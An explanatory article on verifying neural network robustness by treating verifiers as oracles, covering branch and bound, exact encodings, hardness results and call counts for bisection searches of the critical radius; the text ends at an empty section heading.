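# Neural network robustness verification by oracle calls, and the number of calls as a measure of cost

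## What question does a robustness oracle answer?

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on whole sets of inputs, including inputs it has never been run on. The most studied property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's output. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the usual reasons for wanting robustness. Light vandalism can make a self-driving car's vision system miss a stop sign, and a minor edit to a malicious program might get it past a neural malware detector.

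The programs that produce such proofs are called verifiers, and two well-known ones are Marabou and α,β-CROWN. One run of a verifier determines whether the network's prediction stays the same everywhere in one region of inputs. People usually want to know more than this, such as how big a change the network tolerates around a given input, or how far each input feature can move before the prediction changes. Algorithms for these larger tasks run a verifier repeatedly and treat it as an oracle, the complexity theorist's word for a black box that answers one fixed kind of question. Each question is an oracle call, and the number of calls serves as a measure of the algorithm's cost. *Are Safety Guarantees in Neural Networks Safe?* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "NN verifier" and "oracle" interchangeably and states the cost of its main algorithm in calls.

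### Regions around an input

A classifier f takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one class from a finite set. A neural network does this by computing a score for each class and picking the highest. Verification starts after training, so f is a fixed function. Let x be a reference input and c = f(x) its predicted class. Robustness does not require c to be correct, so a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust because its prediction never changes.

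An adversarial example is an input close to x that the network assigns to a class other than c. Most work on this subject defines "close" using one of two shapes of region, an ℓ∞ ball or a box. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every input in which no feature differs from x by more than ε. Albarghouthi's running example is a greyscale image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset, with 784 pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a ball of radius 0.1 around it. A box has one interval per feature, the intervals can have different lengths, and x can be anywhere inside. With x fixed, describing a ball takes one number, while describing a box takes two per feature.

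An example with two features can be checked by hand. Let both features run from 0 to 20, and let the classifier return "blue" when z₁ + 2z₂ ≤ 24 and "red" otherwise. A real network would have a much more crooked boundary. The reference input x = (5, 5) gives 15, so c is blue. The ball of radius 3 is the square in which both features run from 2 to 8. The sum z₁ + 2z₂ is largest at the corner (8, 8), where it is exactly 24, so every point in the square is blue. The ball of radius 4 includes the corner (9, 9), which gives 27 and is red, so (9, 9) is an adversarial example.

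For any region R that contains x, the oracle's question is then:

SAFE(R) = yes if f(z) = c for every z in R, and no otherwise.

A region is called safe if the answer for it is yes. In the example, SAFE is yes for the ball of radius 3 and no for the ball of radius 4.

### What a yes and a no guarantee

No program can try every input in R. The MNIST ball of radius 0.1 has about 10²³⁶ corners, and checking them all would not be enough, since the class can also change in the interior. Verifiers therefore search for a counterexample, a single z in R with f(z) ≠ c. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, write a query in this form, as an input region together with a set of undesired outputs. The result is SAT ("satisfiable") if some input in the region produces an undesired output and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT corresponds to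 SAFE(R) = yes. Verifiers examine whole pieces of the region at a time and discard a piece once bounds on the network's scores rule out a change of class there.

When the oracle answers no, it also returns a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on that input to confirm that the class changes. A yes covers infinitely many inputs and comes with nothing so easy to check, so believing it means trusting the verifier. A yes also describes the network as a mathematical function, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that it may not hold for the deployed network, which uses rounded arithmetic.

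A yes doesn't show whether the class changes just outside R. A no shows that at least one input in R has a different class from x, but not how many do or which of them is nearest to x. For example, the oracle answers no for the ball of radius 4 above, even though the red corner takes up only about 3.5% of its area.

Real verifiers also have a third outcome. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) models a verifier as a function that returns 1 if it proves the region safe, −1 if it finds a counterexample, and 0 if it does neither. A complete verifier never returns 0 if it has enough time, but an incomplete one may return 0 even when the region is safe. Albarghouthi's textbook makes roughly the same distinction by technique. Methods that encode the network as a system of constraints and solve it are complete, while methods that pass a simplified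 outline of the whole region through the network are approximate.

People use incomplete verifiers because they are faster. Deciding SAFE exactly is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that output max(0, t), the most common kind in this literature), so no known algorithm is fast in every case. In practice, complete verifiers run under a time limit, which makes them incomplete on hard regions. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) therefore classifies its experimental results as robust, non-robust, timeout or unknown.

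Authors use the words "sound" and "complete" differently. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call a verifier sound if its "Yes" is always true, and complete if its "No" is reliable too. A "No" from an incomplete tool may only mean "not proved". In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) treat the same kind of program as a tool for finding adversarial examples. They call it sound if every example it reports is genuine, and complete if it reports one whenever one exists. The two papers therefore use the terms in opposite ways, but an oracle for SAFE needs both properties.

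A third use appears in *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026), which calls a safe box a "sound certification" and a box outside which the prediction is certain to change a "complete certification". The second is an enclosing box, which contains every input of class c and may also contain inputs of other classes. For the blue class above, the smallest enclosing box lets z₁ run from 0 to 20 and z₂ from 0 to 12.

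### Why one answer settles many regions

If SAFE(R) = yes, then SAFE(R′) = yes for any part R′ of R that contains x, because every z in R′ is also in R and so f(z) = c. This property makes searching possible.

Safety is monotone, meaning that if a region is safe, every region inside it is safe too. It follows that if a region contains a counterexample, every larger region around it is unsafe. A single call can therefore settle the answer for an unlimited number of other regions. Every search for a safe radius or a safe box relies on this. Elsaleh and colleagues prove a finer version, in which facts that a verifier establishes partway through its work on a region stay true on any smaller region inside it.

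Monotonicity helps more with balls than with boxes. The balls around x are nested, so as the radius grows, the answer changes from yes to no exactly once. Boxes need not be nested, and two boxes can both be safe when the smallest box covering them is not. In the two-feature example, the box with both features from 0 to 8 is safe, since its worst corner gives 8 + 16 = 24. The box with z₁ from 0 to 12 and z₂ from 0 to 6 is also safe, since its worst corner gives 12 + 12 = 24. Neither box contains the other, and the smallest box that covers both has the corner (12, 8), which gives 12 + 16 = 28 and is red.

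### From one question to a search

SAFE is a decision task that takes a region as input and returns yes or no. In a search task, the algorithm has to find the region. Three search tasks are common.

The first task is to find the critical radius, the largest ε at which the ball around x is still safe. In the example it is 3, and the ball has area 36. The second is to find a maximal box, a safe box that stops being safe if any side moves outwards. The square from 0 to 8 is one, with area 64 (its lower sides already lie on the edge of the input space). The third is to find a maximum box, which is defined only relative to a chosen measure and scores highest on it of all safe boxes. If the measure is area, the maximum box is the 12-by-6 box, with 72. If the measure is the length of the shortest side, the square scores higher, with 8 compared to 6.

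A verifier solves none of these tasks in one call. The algorithms that solve them repeatedly propose a region, call the oracle on it, and use the answer to revise the proposal, until no revision is left to try. Papamichail and colleagues call their version "refine & verify" in their work on interval certifications. Elsaleh and colleagues describe the standard procedure for finding the critical radius, in which the algorithm keeps the largest radius proved safe so far and the smallest radius with a known counterexample, and proposes a radius between them.

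Huang and Marques-Silva use the loop for a related task, which is to find a set of features that guarantees the prediction when held fixed, and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Their small example shows where monotonicity helps. The classifier has three features and returns 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃, and 0 otherwise. The reference input is (1, 1, 1), which has class 1, and the changes to the three features may add up to at most 1.

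The algorithm starts with all three fixed. It frees x₁ and calls the oracle, which finds a counterexample at x₁ = 0, so x₁ is fixed again. Next it frees x₂. With x₁ held at 1, the sum x₂ + x₃ cannot exceed 3, which is less than 4, so the answer is yes and x₂ stays free. Freeing x₃ as well leaves the sum at 3 or less, and the answer is yes again. The three calls show that fixing x₁ is enough.

The algorithm never needs to retest x₁. The region only grows as more features become free, so the counterexample that ruled out freeing x₁ would still be there. One call per feature is therefore enough for any network. When Huang and Marques-Silva ran the method on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five input features each, every explanation took exactly five calls to Marabou.

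That argument does not depend on how Marabou works, or even on f being a neural network. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the task is a case of finding a minimal set subject to a monotone predicate, which general algorithms already solve. Any of these algorithms will run given an oracle, and a better verifier can replace the old one without changing the search.

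### Oracle calls and network evaluations

The word "query" has a second meaning in research on black-box attacks, in which the attacker can run a network but cannot see inside it. Researchers there report how many queries an attack needs, but each query is one evaluation of the network on one input. An oracle call concerns every point of a region at once and can take far longer, so comparing the two counts would be misleading. Huang and Marques-Silva allowed Marabou up to 4,800 seconds for a single call on networks with 300 ReLUs, and an ordinary computer evaluates a network of that size in far less than a second.

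Evaluations can refute safety but cannot prove it, since a single input with the wrong class is a counterexample however it was found. According to Baluta and colleagues, attacks give upper bounds on the smallest change that flips the prediction, and verifiers give lower bounds. The two-feature example shows how easily random evaluations can miss a counterexample. The ball of radius 3.1 is unsafe, but its red corner fills only about 0.06% of it, so a thousand points drawn uniformly at random would all be blue about 56% of the time.

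Sampling can still support a different kind of rigorous claim. PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, draws random inputs and decides whether the fraction of adversarial examples in a region is below a threshold, with a chance of error that the user sets in advance. With a threshold of one in a thousand, the correct answer for the ball of radius 3.1 is yes, while the answer to SAFE is no. These answers are consistent because PROVERO tests whether counterexamples are rare enough, while SAFE is false if even one exists. The fraction may well be more useful to someone worried about random noise, but it is much less reassuring against an attacker who searches for counterexamples. PROVERO also handled VGG16, a large image classifier, in about 2,000 seconds, while the verifier ERAN did not scale to it.

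The names of these procedures don't reliably show which kind they are. *MiSS* (2026), a method for explaining classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, has a component called an oracle that evaluates the network on batches of randomly perturbed inputs until a statistical test reaches a decision. A single call therefore contains many evaluations, but its result is still statistical. The oracle also reports how many samples it used. Despite its name, the "perfect attack oracle" in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) either reports that the prediction is correct on the whole set of allowed perturbations or returns a point where it is wrong. When the network classifies x correctly, this oracle answers the same question as SAFE and also gives a counterexample whenever the answer is no.

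## What happens inside one oracle call?

A search algorithm uses SAFE(R) as a single step, but the verifier that carries out that step runs its own search. A network small enough to check by hand shows how this inner search works.

### One call worked by hand

The network has one feature z, two ReLUs and two classes:

h₁ = max(0, z)

h₂ = max(0, z + 1)

blue score = 1.25 + 2h₁

red score = h₂

At the reference input x = 0, blue scores 1.25 and red scores 1, so the class is blue. Let R be the ball of radius 2, which with one feature is just the interval from −2 to 2. Verifiers usually work with the margin, the score of the reference class minus the score of a rival class. Here the margin is m = 1.25 + 2h₁ − h₂, and R is safe if m stays above 0 everywhere in it. (A network with ten classes has nine margins, and all nine have to stay positive.)

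The least compute-intensive way to bound m is to bound each ReLU separately. Over R, h₁ runs from 0 to 2 and h₂ from 0 to 3, so m is at least 1.25 + 0 − 3 = −1.75. This bound is correct but too low to be useful, because it combines h₁ = 0, which requires z ≤ 0, with h₂ = 3, which requires z = 2.

We can get a tighter bound by accounting for how each ReLU depends on z. The graph of a ReLU is a line with one bend, and the usual approximation replaces it with the triangle between the bent line and the straight line that joins its two ends. For h₂ this gives three constraints: h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z + 1 and h₂ ≤ 0.75(z + 2). The triangle for h₁ has the same form. Since all the constraints are linear, finding the lowest m under them is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables. The lowest value is −0.25, at z = 0, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1.5.

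A negative bound does not show that R is unsafe. When the verifier runs the real network at z = 0, it gets h₂ = 1 instead of 1.5, and m = 0.25. The suspected counterexample is therefore not a real one, and R could still be safe or unsafe.

The verifier now splits the inputs into those where the ReLU h₁ is active (z ≥ 0) and those where it is inactive (z < 0). If z ≥ 0, both ReLUs are active and no approximation is needed. Then h₁ = z and h₂ = z + 1, so the margin m = 0.25 + z is at least 0.25. If z < 0, then h₁ = 0 and the triangle for h₂ covers only the interval from −2 to 0. This tightens its upper side to h₂ ≤ 0.5(z + 2), so h₂ is at most 1 and m is again at least 0.25. Both halves are safe, so the oracle returns yes after three linear programs.

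### Exact encodings

A verifier can also pass the whole question to a general-purpose solver. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, call this approach "exact encoding" and name two kinds of solver for it, SMT and mixed-integer programming.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver accepts logical combinations of arithmetic statements. In the example, it looks for numbers that satisfy −2 ≤ z ≤ 2 and m ≤ 0, along with one either-or statement per ReLU. The statement for h₂ is "either z + 1 ≥ 0 and h₂ = z + 1, or z + 1 < 0 and h₂ = 0". The solver picks one side of each either-or statement, checks whether the resulting linear constraints can all hold at once, and backtracks if they can't. If no combination of choices works, R is safe.

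Mixed-integer programming replaces the either-or statement with a switch δ that must equal 0 or 1. For h₂ the constraints are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z + 1, h₂ ≤ 3δ, h₂ ≤ z + 2 − δ.

Setting δ = 1 forces h₂ = z + 1, and setting δ = 0 forces h₂ = 0. The solver then minimises m over all inputs and switch settings. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints would combine into h₂ ≤ 0.75(z + 2), which is the upper side of the triangle above. The triangle approximation is therefore the exact encoding with its switches allowed to take fractional values.

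Both encodings give a complete verifier, but the number of switch settings doubles with each ReLU. The example has four settings, one of which is impossible because z ≥ 0 rules out z + 1 < 0. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes an MNIST classifier with 96 ReLUs using 96 switches, which have about 8 × 10²⁸ settings. Solvers rule out most settings without trying them one by one. Even so, Zhang and colleagues consider exact encoding too slow for large networks.

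### Branch and bound

The hand calculation was a small case of branch and bound, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the state of the art and as the method behind both α,β-CROWN and Marabou. The verifier keeps a list of subproblems, starting with only the original question. It takes a subproblem from the list and calls an approximate verifier, which returns a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is done. If it is negative, the verifier checks the possible counterexample on the real network. If the counterexample is real, the call ends and the answer is no. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU, splits the subproblem into an active and an inactive half, and adds both to the list. If the list becomes empty, the answer is yes.

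The process must end because each split fixes the state of one more ReLU. Once every state is fixed, the network is linear on that piece and the bound can be exact.

So a complete verifier is an algorithm that repeatedly calls an inner oracle, which is an incomplete verifier. The subproblems form a tree, with one inner call per node. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tree size of 163 for α,β-CROWN on an MNIST network with two layers of 256 ReLUs, and 2,535 on a network with four such layers. One outer call on the deeper network therefore involves roughly fifteen times as many inner calls as one on the shallower network.

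### How hard can one call be?

In the worst case, branch and bound splits on every ReLU, and the tree grows exponentially. Verification is NP-complete, so there is reason to doubt that any method avoids such growth on every network.

The NP-complete question is whether R contains a counterexample. It is in NP because a yes answer has a short proof, a list of which ReLUs are active. One linear program recovers a counterexample from that list. The question is also NP-hard, meaning that every problem in NP translates into a question of this kind. Li and colleagues credit this result to Katz and colleagues (2017). SAFE is the opposite question, so strictly speaking it is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a way to give every safe region a short proof.

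Unless P = NP, no verifier answers every call in polynomial time. An algorithm that makes only ten calls may still be impractically slow on some inputs. Complexity theorists define classes of problems by how many calls to an NP oracle they need. However, NP-completeness doesn't imply that a typical call is hard, or determine how fast the worst-case running time grows.

The time a call takes depends partly on d, the number of features, which is only five in the collision-avoidance networks that Huang and Marques-Silva tested. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) studies this dependence. In a network with one hidden layer of n ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along a flat boundary, and the n boundaries cut the input space into roughly nᵈ pieces at most. The network is linear on each piece, so a verifier can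 solve a linear program for each one. With 100 ReLUs, there are on the order of 10⁴ pieces for two features and 10¹⁰ for five. Each further hidden layer adds another d to the exponent.

This running time is polynomial for any fixed d, but the exponent grows with d. A better algorithm would keep d out of the exponent of n, so that adding features multiplied the running time by a factor independent of n. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is W[1]-hard with respect to d. Such an algorithm would therefore imply a similar one for every problem in W[1], which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

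The proof turns a clique problem into a network. The nodes of a graph come in k colours, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each colour, all linked to each other. The network has one feature per colour. Each node gets a number, chosen so that the sum of an edge's two node numbers identifies the edge. For example, if the nodes of one colour are 1 and 2 and the nodes of another are 4 and 8, the four possible edges have the sums 5, 6, 9 and 10. One group of ReLUs produces a spike of height 1 when a feature equals the number of a node of its colour, and another group does so when two features add up to the sum for an edge. The output is the total of the spikes. With three colours, it reaches 6 if the graph has the clique and never exceeds 5 if it doesn't, so a verifier that checks whether the output can exceed 5 solves the clique problem. Because there are as many features as colours, a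 verifier that handled many features efficiently would handle large cliques just as efficiently.

### What changed in October 2026

Froese and colleagues also proved a stronger result, that going through the pieces one by one is essentially optimal, in the sense that no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than in proportion to d. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three parts each.

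The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI announced its own refutation that month. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon followed with proofs meant to be simple.

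The 2025 proof therefore no longer supports the claim that enumeration is essentially optimal, because the hypothesis it relied on has been refuted. The claim could still be true, but someone may also find a faster method for networks with few features. The NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness results stand, since they rest on translations between problems and never used the hypothesis. The hypothesis did imply that W[1]-hard problems have no algorithm of the better kind, so there is now one less reason to believe that.

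None of this makes current verifiers faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from OpenAI's parameters that the version of its algorithm with the best bound only does exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in practical SAT solvers.

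### Making fewer inner calls

Practical progress has come from choosing inner calls more carefully. Classic branch and bound takes subproblems in the order they arise. Zhang and colleagues' tool Oliva starts with those most likely to contain a counterexample, judged by their depth in the tree and how negative their bound is. In their worked example, the whole problem has a bound of −2.1 and its two halves have bounds of −1.8 and −2. The classic method splits both halves and finds a counterexample after seven inner calls. Oliva splits the half with the bound of −2 first and finds one after five. On 690 problems, it achieved speedups of up to 25 times for MNIST and 80 times for the colour-image dataset CIFAR-10.

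A better order helps most when a counterexample exists, because the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. When the region is safe, the verifier has to settle every subproblem, so a better order saves little. Ren and colleagues' comparison on 500 problems fits this. Within 1,000 seconds per problem, Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN only 7, but Oliva proved 284 regions safe and α,β-CROWN proved 364. The tools may well differ in more than the order of their calls, so the ordering did not necessarily cause the gap in proofs.

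Ren and colleagues' own tool, BMiner, targets the safe case. Along one path down the tree, the bound tends to rise with every split until it turns positive. Only the depth where that happens, which they call the verdict boundary, matters. Classic branch and bound tests every depth on the way down, while BMiner splits several ReLUs at once and skips the depths in between. Its exponential version tries jumps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 splits until a bound is positive, then finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap. Its gradient version extrapolates along a straight line. If the bound is −2 at the top and −1.5 after four splits, it has risen a quarter of the way to zero, so the next attempt is at sixteen splits.

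This relies on the bound rising along a path, which usually happens but, unlike the monotonicity of safety, is not guaranteed. α,β-CROWN re-optimises its approximation at each node, and the bound sometimes gets worse after a split. Ren and colleagues found no such drop on 97% to 99% of paths for four networks, but the figure was only 72% for the deeper MNIST network. A drop can waste calls but cannot produce a wrong proof, because BMiner still has to prove every piece.

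The gradient version cut the average time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, and the exponential version cut it by about 4%. On some problems the gradient version was up to 16.7% slower because its estimate overshot the boundary and it had to go back.

Ren and colleagues also counted node visits on two problems where the gradient version did better than the exponential one. On the larger problem, the gradient version averaged 6.1 visits on paths of 16 to 40 splits, and the exponential version averaged 11. But most paths were short, and on paths of at most seven splits the gradient version needed more visits, 6.1 to the exponential version's 3.7. Multiplying the averages by the numbers of paths gives about 12,500 visits for the gradient version and 12,200 for the exponential one. The gradient version seems to have done better despite making slightly more inner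 calls, so the visits presumably differed in how much computation they took.

Li and colleagues divide the work differently, in a method meant for Ising solvers, which are specialized hardware that searches for the best setting of many two-valued variables. A master query returns a proposed state, active or inactive, for every ReLU in the network. A linear program on an ordinary computer then checks whether any input in the region produces those states and, if so, finds how low the margin can go. If no input produces them, the method adds a constraint, called a cut, that rules out that proposal and others like it.

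The strength of the cuts determines how many queries the method needs. In the hand-worked network, the proposal "h₁ active, h₂ inactive" is impossible, and those two states are enough to show it. Li and colleagues use Helly's theorem, a result about when convex sets share a point, to prove that such a conflict never needs more than d + 1 ReLUs from one layer, given the states of the earlier layers. They tested this on a network with four features and 24 ReLUs that detects forged banknotes. A conflict among five of its first-layer ReLUs rules out 2¹⁹ of the 2²⁴ possible settings at once. The table sums the per-input averages over six radii.

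| Type of cut | Master queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,332 | 40.8 |
| Helly | 580 | 3.04 |
| Both together | 538 | 4.50 |

Using both kinds of cut took the fewest queries but was almost 50% slower than using Helly cuts alone. The master queries in this test ran on Gurobi, a conventional solver. On Ising hardware, each query might take long enough to make using both worthwhile.

The count of master queries also excludes the linear programs solved to find each cut. In this network, a Helly cut needs up to eleven, with at most three to find the layer where the conflict arises and eight to test the ReLUs in that layer. At that maximum, 580 queries would require about 6,400 linear programs, compared with roughly 4,300 for standard cuts, which need one per query. Helly cuts could therefore require more linear programs than standard cuts even though they are 13 times faster.

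The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. For one hidden layer, Li and colleagues bound the number of master queries by a polynomial of degree 2d + 1 in the number of ReLUs, whereas the polynomial for plain enumeration has only degree d.

### Which oracle does a count refer to?

The hand-worked question took one call to a complete verifier, or three calls to an approximate one. Trying every switch setting would have meant solving four linear programs. All three counts are correct, but each is for a different oracle, so a call count means little unless the author names the oracle.

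Tree node counts work well for comparing two searches that use the same approximate verifier, as BMiner and α,β-CROWN roughly do, but badly across tools, because a node may require one pass of bounds through the network in one tool and a full linear program in another. The number of linear programs solved is a more uniform measure, but it leaves out the master queries in Li and colleagues' method, and linear programs grow with the network. Any of these inner counts can also change if a verifier reuses work from one outer call in the next.

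Huang and Marques-Silva's figure of five calls per explanation is informative because they name Marabou as the oracle. Five calls to Marabou could involve thousands of tree nodes, whereas the same number of calls to an approximate verifier would involve only five nodes and might not answer any of the queries.

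## How many calls does it take to find the largest safe radius?

Suppose the oracle is a complete verifier that always finishes. The critical radius r of an input x is then the one radius at which the oracle's answer changes from yes to no.

### Bisection

Bisection keeps track of two radii, lo and hi. The ball of radius lo is safe and the ball of radius hi is not, so r is at least lo and less than hi. The search can always start with lo = 0, since that ball contains only x. For hi, the distance from x to any input of another class will do, and confirming the class of that input takes one evaluation of the network and no oracle call. The algorithm then repeats two steps until hi − lo is no larger than a tolerance τ:

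1. Set m = (lo + hi)/2 and call the oracle on the ball of radius m.
2. If the answer is yes, replace lo with m. If it is no, replace hi with m.

In the two-feature example, where the critical radius is 3, we can start with lo = 0 and hi = 4. The oracle answers yes at 2, yes at 3, no at 3.5 and no at 3.25. After four calls we know that r is at least 3 and less than 3.25.

Every call halves the gap between lo and hi, whichever answer comes back. After k calls the gap is the original hi − lo divided by 2ᵏ, so the search can stop once 2ᵏ is at least (hi − lo)/τ. The number of calls is therefore

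k = ⌈log₂((hi − lo)/τ)⌉,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. In the example, a tolerance of 0.25 gives 4/0.25 = 16 = 2⁴, hence four calls. The formula contains neither the number of features nor the size of the network, although both affect how long each call takes. Extra precision costs few calls: a tolerance ten times smaller adds three or four.

Many image formats store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the critical radius is one of these 256 numbers. A ball of radius 255 contains every possible image, so the search can start with hi = 256 and count that radius as unsafe without a call. With τ = 1, the search takes log₂ 256 = 8 calls. If r is 12, for example, the oracle answers no at 128, 64, 32 and 16, yes at 8 and 12, and no at 14 and 13. Trying the radii in order from 1 would take 13 calls here and 255 in the worst case.

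### Why no yes/no method needs fewer

Suppose r is one of N candidates and a method makes at most k calls, each of which returns only yes or no. The method can choose each question based on earlier answers, but the sequence of answers determines its final result. There are at most 2ᵏ such sequences. If N is greater than 2ᵏ, two candidates must produce the same sequence, so the method returns the same result for both and is wrong about at least one. Any method that is always right therefore needs at least ⌈log₂ N⌉ calls in the worst case. Seven calls can distinguish at most 128 candidates, so 8 is the minimum for the 256 whole-number radii.

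The argument also works with a tolerance. Each possible result is then an interval no longer than τ, and covering the range from lo to hi takes at least (hi − lo)/τ of these intervals. The minimum number of calls is the number that bisection uses.

This proof holds whatever regions the method asks about, so asking about boxes instead of balls wouldn't help. It assumes that the method learns only yes or no from each call, whereas real verifiers also return a counterexample. It also covers only the worst case. Someone who correctly guesses that r is 12 can confirm it with two calls, a yes at 12 and a no at 13.

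### Doubling when there is no upper limit

Unlike pixel brightness, some features have no natural limit, such as the numbers that represent a word inside a language model. For these, the usual solution is to start with a small radius, double it until the oracle answers no, and then bisect between the last two radii.

Suppose the critical radius r is 0.05 and the search starts at s = 0.01, doubling the radius until the oracle returns no. The oracle returns yes at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and no at 0.08, for four calls. Bisecting the interval from 0.04 to 0.08 to a tolerance of 0.001 takes ⌈log₂(0.04/0.001)⌉ = 6 more, for a total of ten. In general, the doubling stage takes ⌊log₂(r/s)⌋ + 2 calls if r is at least s, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and one call if r is smaller.

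When the features are bounded, doubling may or may not save calls. If they run from 0 to 1, plain bisection can start with hi = 1 and always takes ⌈log₂ 1000⌉ = 10 calls at the same tolerance.

| Critical radius | Doubling calls | Bisection calls after doubling | Total | Plain bisection from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 8 | 14 | 10 |

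*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) applies this routine to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The networks classify reviews as positive or negative, and each region allows changes to the numbers that represent one word. The search doubles the radius from 0.01, then bisects for a fixed number of steps n rather than to a fixed tolerance. If at least one doubling step succeeds, bisection starts with a gap equal to lo, so n steps leave an error of at most r/2ⁿ. Ten steps find r to within 0.1%, whether it is 0.05 or 50.

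That error bound assumes a complete verifier, but Liu and colleagues' verifier is incomplete. Their search returns a radius that the verifier proved safe, which may be well below the critical radius. They compare verifiers by this radius, since a more precise verifier should prove a larger one on the same network and sentence. On transformers with six layers, the better of their two methods proved radii up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier verifier's. The difference was small on transformers with one layer.

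### Measuring critical radii in practice

Researchers often test a network at one fixed radius and report the share of images on which it is robust, but the choice of radius can change which network looks better. Bosman, Berger and colleagues give an example with two MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. At radius 0.012, the first network is robust on 100% of the images and the second on 93%. At radius 0.04, the first drops to 49% and the second only to 66%. Bosman and colleagues therefore estimate the critical radius for each image and study the distribution of these values, which they call a robustness distribution.

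The main experiment used 12 MNIST networks and up to 100 training and 100 test images per network, excluding images the network misclassified. This gave 2,301 searches, each over 200 candidate radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. The oracle was a complete branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of one hour per call. Even the smallest radius may be unsafe, so each search has 201 possible results, and bisection needs at most 8 calls.

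In plain bisection, each radius depends on the previous answer, so the calls must run one at a time. Bosman and colleagues used k-binary search, which runs k calls at once. If a call returns yes, the search cancels any calls still running at smaller radii, because monotonicity implies that their answers are also yes. A no likewise makes calls at larger radii unnecessary.

Running calls in parallel saves time but uses more calls. The balls are nested, so k simultaneous answers can form only k + 1 patterns, and one round divides the range into k + 1 parts. If all calls took equally long, running two at a time would take up to 5 rounds and 10 calls to search the 201 possible results. Running eight at a time would take up to 3 rounds and 24 calls.

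In practice, searches on the training images that ran one call at a time averaged 12.7 calls, well above the maximum of 8. This was because 5,968 of the 14,547 calls ended without an answer, nearly all because they ran out of memory. Counting only the calls that returned an answer, the average was about 7.5 per search, as the theory predicts. Running two calls at a time gave the lowest average, 11.8. Running eight at a time raised the average to 28.5 calls, but the average search took 1.2 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for one at a time. Every version eventually found the same radii.

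The average critical radius on test images was between 0.027 and 0.068, depending on the network, so most of the search range up to 0.399 was unnecessary. But leaving out the upper half would have saved only one call per search, because bisection rules out that half in one call.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If this holds in general, a modest sample of images could be enough to estimate how robust a network is on the rest. The evidence is somewhat weak, because the results no longer supported a log-normal distribution when Bosman and colleagues repeated the test on five networks with 400 other images each. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples of rounded values, but the log-normal fit could also be only approximate. They found no significant difference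 between training and test images.

An image with a large critical radius for one network often has a large one for another, but not reliably. The rank correlation between two networks' critical radii averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that both networks rank the images identically.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed inputs, raised the average critical radius of the least robust MNIST network from about 0.03 to as much as 0.27. It also made verification harder, with about 60 to 70 times as many time-outs for that network.

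The method worked much less well on colour images and traffic signs, even with α,β-CROWN as the verifier. For one adversarially trained traffic-sign network, 85% of the searches had failed calls between the largest radius proved safe and the smallest with a known counterexample. The average gap between those two radii was 0.029, about seven times the step between candidate radii. For a CIFAR-10 network, the verifier returned no answer at any radius for between 30% and 62% of the images, depending on how the network had been trained.

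Such searches can also help researchers choose test problems. For their comparison of verifiers, Zhang and colleagues picked a radius for each image by searching between 0/255 and 16/255, raising the radius after a proof and lowering it after a counterexample. This presumably excluded problems with radii so small or so large that any verifier would solve them quickly.

### Brightness, contrast and confidence

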